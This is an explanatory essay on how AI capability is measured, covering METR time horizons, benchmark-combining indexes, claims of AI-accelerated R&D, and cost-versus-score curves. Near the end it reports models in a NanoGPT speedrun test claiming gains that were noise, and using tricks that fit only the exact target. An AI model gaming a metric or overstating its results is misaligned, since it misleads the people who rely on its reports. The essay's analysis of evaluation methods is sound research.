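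Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a score for each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of how the models compare in ability, even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

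Length may not predict difficulty for much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the steady relationship should continue beyond the present range. If week-long tasks were barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a modest improvement could raise horizons from a day to a week. Length also predicts difficulty poorly in some other areas. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, human time correlated only weakly with AI success.

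### What errors in the human times would do

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no substantive evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He objects that many of the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR had itself listed several ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, no task involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes.

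Witkin's point about the sample is fair, but how much it matters depends on whether one wants to know the horizons themselves or how fast they double. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its true value, but the doubling time would still be right. The doubling time is wrong only if the proportional error changes with task length. Suppose the one-hour tasks do take an hour, but those listed as 16 hours really take 8. Progress from the first to the second would then be three doublings instead of four, and a doubling time of 4 months would become 5.3 months.

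Errors of this kind are plausible because the times for long tasks are more often guesses, and they could go in either direction. METR thinks its times are probably too long, since its contractors lack the context that professionals have. But it averages only the successful attempts, so if a task defeats most people and two fast experts finish it, their times make it look shorter than it would be for a typical professional. A forecaster can therefore rely more on the doubling time than on any single horizon, but should still allow for unmeasured error in the doubling time.

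### Comparing the work itself

In OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compare the agent's finished work with a human professional's, and nobody is timed. The tasks are based on the work of people in 44 occupations, who have an average of 14 years' experience. These occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, so the tasks cover a far wider range than METR's suite. The researchers published 220 of the tasks and an automated grader.

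GDPval found that the best models of 2025 were approaching the experts in the quality of their work, and that results were improving roughly linearly over time. This is compatible with the exponential growth in METR's time horizons. Suppose a fixed set of tasks each take four hours, and the slope is 0.6, as in the earlier example. If an agent's horizon doubles at regular intervals from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, its success rate on those tasks goes from 23% to 35%, 50%, 65% and 77%. That increase is close to linear until the score nears 100%. GDPval scores come from comparisons rather than passes and failures, but something similar could be happening.

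Experts can judge qualities that automatic tests miss, such as whether a report is clear or a design is good. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. GDPval's standard is also easy to understand, because an agent whose work experts prefer half the time has matched the professionals on those tasks.

But such a score doesn't extend naturally past that point. If experts prefer an agent's work 90% of the time, that doesn't show whether the agent could handle a project ten times as long. The score also still depends on the test conditions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more reasoning effort, more task context and more scaffolding.

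## Capability as one underlying ability inferred from many benchmarks

METR has to pay skilled people to attempt tasks before it can estimate a time horizon. A cheaper approach uses benchmark scores that developers and testers have already published. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and general knowledge too, so statisticians can treat each score as partial evidence of one underlying ability and estimate that ability from all the scores together. The estimate places models on a single scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

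The idea of inferring one ability from many tests comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and intelligence tests summarize this pattern as an IQ score. AI models may show the same pattern simply because newer models have had more and better training, which raises most scores at once. A child's height and vocabulary also rise together, though no single ability causes both. The pattern justifies a summary number, but it doesn't prove that models have a single general ability.

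### Comparing agents that took different tests

Item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams, assumes that a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

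$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a score between 0% and 100%. If ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high if a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, which happens when a benchmark's questions are similarly difficult.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. An agent that scores 27% has an ability of −1, and one that scores 88% has an ability of 2, so they are 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put the agents 1.5 units apart.

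An agent that has taken two benchmarks can help us compare agents that have taken only one of them. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and only agent B took both.

| | Ability | Benchmark 1 (difficulty 0) | Benchmark 2 (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −1 | 27% | not tested (predicted: 2%) |
| Agent B | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Agent C | 4 | not tested (predicted: 98%) | 73% |

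B's ability of 2 comes from its score on benchmark 1. B scored 27% on benchmark 2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1 unit above B's ability, at 3. C scored 73% on the same benchmark, so C's ability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. C is therefore 5 units more able than A, although the two have no benchmark in common.

The researchers know only the scores, so a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This takes a few seconds. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer scores because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

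The scores can't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with continuously updated data and a scale of larger numbers. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Ho and colleagues used models that set a new record at release to estimate that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 0.55 units is roughly 13 to 16 index points, depending on which version of Sonnet is meant.

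A model's place on the scale predicts its individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average $R^2$ was 0.81. Ho and colleagues also compared models' estimated abilities with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had tested, and it predicted the time horizons of the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Predicting time horizons from one benchmark at a time gave a median $R^2$ of 0.62. Combining many benchmarks therefore appears to measure something that most single benchmarks measure less well.

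The estimates are least certain at the frontier. On a very hard benchmark, most models score close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat. With a slope of 1, the difference between 2% and 4% is about 0.7 units of capability, the same as between 50% and 67%. On a test of 100 questions, two lucky answers could raise a score from 2% to 4%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

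The index also depends on how people ran the original tests. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, consistently, but took the results for most of them from other sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. Ho and colleagues left out agents with harnesses built for a particular benchmark, because these agents would seldom have scores on other benchmarks and could make a model look better than it generally is. So the index measures models in fairly ordinary harnesses. It doesn't account for speed or price, and it doesn't hold token budgets equal, so part of its rise may come from models using more computation.

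The choice of benchmarks also affects the ability estimate. Each benchmark counts as one item, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest fitting individual questions instead, as item response theory normally does. They used whole benchmarks because many testers don't publish results for each question.

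### One number or a profile

Two models with the same overall ability can be good at different things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

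Greg Burnham looked for separate patterns in nearly the same data and found two that explained most of the variation. One was roughly the general ability that the index measures. He called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A second number would therefore capture some of what the index leaves out.

A more detailed alternative is to describe capability as a profile of several abilities, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. In 2025, José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues proposed demand scales, on which the tester rates how much each task demands of each ability. An agent's level on each scale is the demand at which it begins to fail.

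Suppose one agent has level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in legal knowledge, and another has the reverse. They might get the same score on a single overall scale. But if a contract task requires level 4 legal knowledge and only level 2 reasoning, the second agent will probably succeed and the first will probably fail. A tester who has both agents' ability profiles can predict this before anyone tries either agent on contracts, and can explain why the first would fail.

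The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the abilities and rate the tasks consistently. Benchmark names aren't a reliable guide to what they test, because a mathematics question may mainly test whether a model can follow a long description. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) examines a benchmark question by question to find out which capabilities it really measures.

The better description depends on the decision. A hospital choosing an agent to summarise patient records needs a profile, since an excellent coding score could raise the overall number without the agent being any better at summarising records. Someone who wants to know how fast AI as a whole is improving needs some kind of total, and the general pattern in the scores is strong enough to make one informative. Any total still depends on how much weight each skill gets, which was also the central problem with averaging over all possible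 environments.

### What the steps on the scale mean

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing positions in a race, where the gap between first and second might be a tenth of a second or an hour. An interval scale also has equal steps. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one object can be twice as long as another.

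The capability index is not a ratio scale. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 66% higher than GPT-4's 1.60, but it would have been only 9% higher if Ho and colleagues had added 10 to every model's score. The index therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4.

It's harder to say whether the index is an interval scale. Its charts make it look like one, because a straight line suggests steady progress and a steeper one suggests faster progress. But the size of each step depends on the curve $\sigma$, which the researchers chose. For example, if three agents score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark, statisticians could use any of several standard S-shaped curves to turn those scores into abilities.

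| Assumed curve | Step from 27% to 50% | Step from 50% to 88% | Second step relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the index (symmetrical) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 times |
| Slow to leave 0%, quick to reach 100% | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 times |
| Quick to leave 0%, slow to reach 100% | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 times |

All three curves put the agents in the same order and fit the three scores perfectly. They differ only in how far above the second agent they place the third.

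Using many benchmarks limits the choice of curve, because a badly chosen curve will predict some scores poorly. But this works only if the same curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark, and real benchmarks have curves of different shapes. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, so the curve starts there instead of at 0%. A benchmark with broken questions may level off below 100%. If every benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

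A unit of ability would have a clearer meaning if all the benchmarks had the same slope. If every slope were 1, one more unit would multiply an agent's odds of success by 2.7 on every benchmark, whether easy or hard. Chess ratings work similarly, since a given difference in rating always corresponds to the same odds of winning. But if some benchmarks have a slope of 1 and others a slope of 2, one more unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on the first group and by 7.4 on the second. Even with equal slopes, a unit would measure a change in the odds of answering test questions correctly, and a model whose odds on a mathematics test are ten times higher is not obviously ten times better at mathematics.

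### Why one chart is straight and the other curves upwards

The frontier of Epoch AI's index has risen in roughly straight lines, while time horizons have grown exponentially. These trends are compatible because the two scales have a close, roughly exponential relationship. Ho and colleagues estimate that a model's time horizon in minutes is about $e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$, where $C$ is its ability.

| Model | Ability | Time horizon from the formula |
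|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

By this formula, the horizon doubles each time ability rises by about 0.19 units. At 0.55 units a year, it doubles roughly every four months. Linear growth in ability therefore means exponential growth in the horizon.

The two scales rank the three models in the same order, but which advance was bigger depends on the scale. The step from GPT-4 to o1 was almost twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5 in units of ability (0.68 against 0.37), but less than a third as large in minutes of human work (42 against 135).

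METR's method has nearly the same mathematical form as the index. It also predicts success by passing a difference through the logistic curve, but it uses the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty. The logarithm of the time horizon therefore serves as the measure of ability, and the exponential growth appears when METR converts the result back into minutes. This conversion is reasonable because METR timed people on the tasks, and hours are meaningful to an employer. But equal steps in human time needn't be equal steps in difficulty for an AI, and Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes they are not.

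The index itself can also be written in exponential form. If $S = e^{C}$ and $T = e^{D}$, the formula becomes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S^{\alpha}}{S^{\alpha} + T^{\alpha}}$$

This predicts exactly the same scores. A gain of 0.55 units of $C$ per year is equivalent to 73% growth in $S$ per year. So no benchmark result could show whether ability "really" grows by a constant amount or by a constant percentage. A forecaster has to pick the scale that suits the question, such as hours for predicting how long a project an agent can take on, or the index for predicting next year's score on a benchmark.

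### Can the index show that progress has sped up?

Many uses of the index don't require a one-point gap to mean the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. The index can show that one model is better than another, or how many months one company took to match another. It can also predict a missing benchmark score, which anyone can check against the real result.

A sudden acceleration in progress shows up on a capability index even if a point doesn't represent the same gain in capability at every level. Suppose the index rises by 10 points a year until a certain day and by 20 points a year afterwards. Any smooth change of scale, such as gradually stretching high scores relative to low ones, multiplies both rates near that day by about the same factor, so the later rate is still about twice the earlier one. A gradual acceleration may disappear when the scale changes, because the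 early and late models are at different levels, where the change has different effects.

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began rising faster in April 2024. It rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. But their method isn't very reliable on its own. When they applied it to simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average.

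Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a different test, fitting eight kinds of trend to the earlier part of the data and comparing how well each predicted the later part. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described these measures best, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models such as o3. But several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data don't establish that there was a sharp bend.

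A change in the tests could also produce a bend. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time. As models began to improve at long chains of reasoning, researchers wrote more tests of it. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in April 2024 or later, and many of these test mathematics, coding or computer use.

Suppose models gain 2 points a year in reasoning and 1 point a year in general knowledge, and neither rate changes. If reasoning makes up a quarter of the tests, the average gain is 1.25 points a year. If newer tests raise its share to three quarters, the average gain is 1.75. Measured progress is then 40% faster, although the models are improving at the same rates as before. The other measures aren't fully independent checks, because METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer, multi-step ones, and mostly the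 longer ones distinguish stronger models.

Epoch AI's fourth measure comes from a single benchmark, WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code. It showed no acceleration, as one would expect if changes in the mix of tests had caused the bend. But Epoch AI points out that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend reliably. WeirdML also allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have recently trained their models.

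The mathematics index is evidence that the acceleration is real, since a shift from general knowledge to reasoning can't explain an acceleration within mathematics. But the harder tests in the index are also newer, so the choice of tests could still have some effect. Progress in mathematics and programming probably sped up in 2024. There is much less evidence about other work, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check automatically.

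### The claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled

The size of the steps matters most for a recent claim about AI speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation inside the company. One of the main measures was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR concludes that in one year Anthropic made about as much progress as would have taken two years at the historical rate.

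This conclusion holds only if a point gained in 2026 represents as much improvement as a point gained earlier. Suppose the index rose by 10 points in the year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after. If each later point represents only about half as much improvement, the pace hasn't changed. If each represents one and a half times as much, the pace has almost tripled. The scores can't be used to tell which is right, and the 95% interval doesn't cover this uncertainty because it is calculated taking the scale as given.

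The choice of data also matters. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Both 1.1 and 1.4 are outside the 95% interval. If the true figure were 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration.

It also matters whether progress sped up or jumped once. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise. He argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper rise. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express mentions three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026. That period is too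 short to easily distinguish a lasting change of pace from a few good results, and outsiders can't test the models.

METR has other evidence that doesn't depend on the steps of the index. Its researchers examined data on computing and staff and interviewed about 15 employees. They are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. These self-reports are weak evidence for a specific number, but they support the view that AI is speeding up the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully judge the rest of the case. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is therefore better supported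 than its estimate that the pace has doubled.

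## Capability as a curve of score against spending

The scores behind Epoch AI's index come from tests with many different budgets, and most of the tests record a model's score at only one budget. A single score is enough if more spending would hardly change it. If more spending would have kept raising the score, it reflects how much the tester spent as well as the agent's capability. The alternative is to treat the whole curve of score against spending as the agent's capability, and to choose a summary number only once its purpose is clear.

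*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for taking cost into account. The researchers retested three elaborate agents with high reported accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. If an agent's code failed the example tests that came with a problem, the agent debugged it, reflected on the mistake or explored other solutions. One of the simpler methods just asked the same model again, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed.

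The simple method was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more, and the third over 50 times more. Many people had credited planning and reflection with gains that plain retrying could match. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that testers should control for cost even if they only want to find good designs, because anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more retries. They add that elaborate designs may still help with problems harder than HumanEval's.

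AISI is more concerned about the opposite mistake, in which a low budget makes a capable model look incapable. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound.

### Summarizing an agent's own curve

In July 2026, METR reviewed ten numbers that testers can calculate from score curves. The two agents from the first section, and an invented human added for comparison, illustrate how these numbers differ.

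| Budget | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| Agent B | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Human | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If each score rises by the same amount whenever the budget grows by the same factor between these budgets, a score is halfway between its $10 and $100 values at about $32, because $32 is about 3.2 times $10 and $100 is about 3.2 times $32.

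The most common summary is the score at a fixed budget, which favours A at $10 and B at $100.

One can also compare the cost of reaching a given score. To reach 40%, A needs at most $1, the smallest budget it was tested with, and B needs $10. The human needs about $56, because 40% is three quarters of the way from 10% to 50%, and $10^{1.75}$ is about 56. But to reach 50%, A needs $1,000 and B only $32, and A doesn't reach 60% at any tested budget.

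McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the gains came mainly from solving tasks that earlier models could not solve and from solving tasks more reliably. Savings in tokens were smaller and less consistent. The cost of reaching a fixed score would capture such savings but miss much of the progress, because an old model has no cost to compare with on tasks it could not solve.

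A third option is to raise the budget until the score stops rising and report that score. This works reasonably well for A, which gains only 2 points from its last tenfold increase in budget, but not for B, which is still gaining 20. One could instead report these gains as the return to additional spending. But the return doesn't measure how high the score is. An agent that climbed from 0% to 60% over the same budgets would have the same return as B.

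A tester who can put a dollar value on each percentage point can combine score and cost into a single number. Suppose each point is worth $1 and the user picks the best of the four budgets. A is best at $1, where its score is worth $40 and the user keeps $39. B is best at $10, where the user keeps $30. If each point is worth $10, the user would spend $10 on A and keep $440, or spend $100 on B and keep $500. So A is better for low-value work and B for high-value work. This calculation assumes that every point is worth the same, which is often wrong. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

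Some testers avoid choosing a number and report the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no rival beats on both score and cost. In the example, the frontier is A at $1 and $10 and B at $100 and $1,000. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots this frontier for each of nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model was on it in only one benchmark.

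### Comparing the curve with a human's

METR's time horizon bases task difficulty on human performance, but it scores each attempt as a success or failure and doesn't match the agent's spending to the human's. Testers who have full curves for both the agent and the human can compare the two at any budget.

An agent's human-equivalent spending at a given budget is the amount of money a human would need to match the agent's score. With $100, agent A scores 48%, which would take about $89 of human work to match, and agent B scores 60%, which would take about $178. A human scores 50% with $100. If the agents had to beat that score to pass, A would fail and B would pass, but the pass-or-fail result wouldn't show that A missed by 2 points.

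The expenditure horizon is the largest equal budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the human:

$$X_A = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

Here $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the agent's and the human's scores with budget $x$, and sup is the upper limit of the budgets that satisfy the condition. Between $10 and $100, A's score rises from 45% to 48% and the human's from 10% to 50%, so the human catches up with A at about $88. The human catches up with B at about $316, where both score 70%.

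METR also proposes measuring the most money an agent can save. The saving at each budget is what a human would cost for the same score minus what the agent costs. The largest saving is about $65 for A, at a budget of about $9, and about $79 for B, at a budget of about $79.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 | 45% | 40% | A |
| Score at $100 | 48% | 60% | B |
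| Cost of reaching 40% | $1 | $10 | A |
| Cost of reaching 50% | $1,000 | $32 | B |
| Human-equivalent spending at $10 | $75 | $56 | A |
| Human-equivalent spending at $100 | $89 | $178 | B |
| Expenditure horizon | $88 | $316 | B |
| Largest saving over a human | $65 | $79 | B |

All these numbers come from the same curves, so no further testing could show which agent is better in general. Comparing the agents with a human doesn't show it either, because their order by human-equivalent spending still depends on the budget. The expenditure horizon doesn't require the tester to choose a budget, but it is biased in its own way because it depends only on where the human catches up. It doesn't reflect that A leads the human by 40 points at $1 while B leads by only 20.

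The horizon is also unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small shift in either curve moves the crossing point a long way. If both agents scored 5 points higher at every budget, A's horizon would rise from $88 to about $120, but B's would rise from $316 to about $562.

### The price of a correct answer

For tasks with a right answer, a buyer may care most about what one correct answer costs. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success:

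$$\text{cost-of-pass} = \frac{\text{cost of one attempt}}{\text{probability of success}}$$

If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 25% of the time, the agent needs four attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $8.

Testers have to calculate the expected cost of a correct answer separately for each problem. Suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt, solves half the problems in a benchmark every time and never solves the rest. A correct answer costs $2 on the first half, and the agent can't produce one on the second half at any cost. Dividing $2 by the average success rate of 50% gives $4, which is wrong for both halves. To handle this, Erol and colleagues add a human expert, who they assume is nearly always right, and use whichever is cheaper for each problem. If the expert charges $50, the average cost in this example is $26.

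Their results show why neither accuracy nor price is enough by itself. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, pairing the expert with GPT-4o cost an average of $14.01 per problem, while pairing the expert with the reasoning model o3-mini cost $2.03. On two-digit addition, which nearly every model gets right, the cheapest small model was the best choice. Asking a model three or four times and taking the most common answer didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of the six test sets. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the prices are long out of date.

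Like Yudkowsky's bits per unit of resource, cost-of-pass is a ratio of results to resources, and it can favour agents that stop early. For cost-of-pass, this does no harm if attempts are independent, so that another try has the same chance of success as the first, and if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Attempts are often not independent, since an agent's repeated runs on a given task tend to all succeed or all fail.

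A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, an inexpensive model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once. Five attempts per fault with this model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

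The results were very different for mathematics problems without an automatic checker. Increasing the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, the success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because these methods failed to pick out almost all the additional correct answers.

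Even in programming, a checker available in the test may not exist in real use. On SWE-bench Lite, the benchmark's own marking tests identify a working fix, but a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling a result "oracle-assisted" if the agent retries only because the evaluator knows that its answer was wrong. Such a result leaves out the cost of deciding when to retry. In the earlier example, checking each $2 attempt for $1 would raise the cost of a correct answer from $8 to $12.

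McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this kind of help matters by letting models submit many answers to each task. They told the models whether each answer was right in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, submitting repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Both figures count the best answer in each run, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. Many published score curves are therefore closer to what an agent could achieve with a perfect checker than to what a user would get.

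### How much a larger budget reveals

AISI's strongest evidence that budgets matter comes from its hacking tasks, which require an agent to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI estimates that the best current models can complete tasks of roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability at 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of roughly 14 hours at 50 million. AISI argued in an earlier post, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that evaluators need large token budgets for such tests.

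The token budget affects the trend as well as the level, because newer models gain more from additional tokens. AISI found a 60% steeper trend at the larger budget, so if horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one. A forecaster who used the smaller budget could therefore be wrong about when a dangerous ability will arrive, even if every measurement was accurate.

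AISI's plausible explanation is that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a long time horizon. In the cheapest successful runs on 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, each doubling of the time a skilled human needs multiplied the tokens an agent needs by between about 1.6 and 2. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

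The 14-hour figure is less certain. AISI says the longest task in its hacking suite takes 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task in the test. METR also quotes AISI as saying that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons. Evaluators can therefore deliberately set a tight cap to keep an easy test useful, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the most a model can do.

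McFadyen and colleagues covered more kinds of work. They ran six models on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, using the same simple harness, with ten attempts at each task. When a run became too long for a model to read, the harness replaced the older part with a summary. For four of the benchmarks, the table compares the usual budget with the larger one used in the study. The last column roughly estimates how much a tenfold increase in budget would add to the score if the score kept rising at the same rate.

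| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |

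McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. But the gain on Terminal-Bench is small mainly because its budget increased only slightly, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. SWE-Bench Pro does seem close to flat for most models, and HealthBench is flatter still, since all six models stopped improving within its usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suspects that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

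The way an agent divides its budget also affects the curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 42% of the questions on average, while ten short runs with the same total budget together solved 61%, counting a question as solved if any run solved it. On FrontierMath, ten short runs raised the success rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did better with one long run. A score curve therefore needs a note on how the agent divided its budget, as well as the total.

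### The expenditure horizon on a real problem

Before METR proposed the expenditure horizon, some benchmarks had already plotted the scores of people and agents on the same chart. RE-Bench (2024), the set of research engineering problems that METR later used for its time horizons, compared these scores over a range of time budgets and costs. Agents scored higher than people with small budgets but lower with large ones, so the curves crossed. METR (2026) notes that PaperBench (2025) found a similar crossing, but that neither benchmark used the crossing point to measure the agent's capability.

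METR explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit it can reach, but some fruit is too high for it however much is spent. This also explains why a company can't keep getting cheap improvements by running the same agent again. The first run has already found the improvements the agent can make, while a person can go on to harder ones.

METR tested the new measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The contest suits the test because it has a clear score, progress has been steady, and the methods resemble those companies use for much larger models.

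METR first had to estimate what progress costs when people do the work. In interviews, two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each contribution from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates to match the interviews. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,500 after rounding, at a wage of $150 an hour.

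METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve a version from March 2026. The spending included 32 chips for experiments, which made up about 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The improvements claimed by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, and both models had expenditure horizons of $0. GPT-5.5 reached a horizon of $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300, with real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

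These are small amounts compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for the exact target, such as stopping the training as soon as it reached the required standard. METR also tried starting from a much older version, but discarded those runs because the models seemed to draw on improvements that people had made since.

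The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR considers the order of the two models roughly stable, although it reverses in the first row. The $14,400 figure is higher than the agent's maximum budget, so it depends on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have made little further progress with more money.

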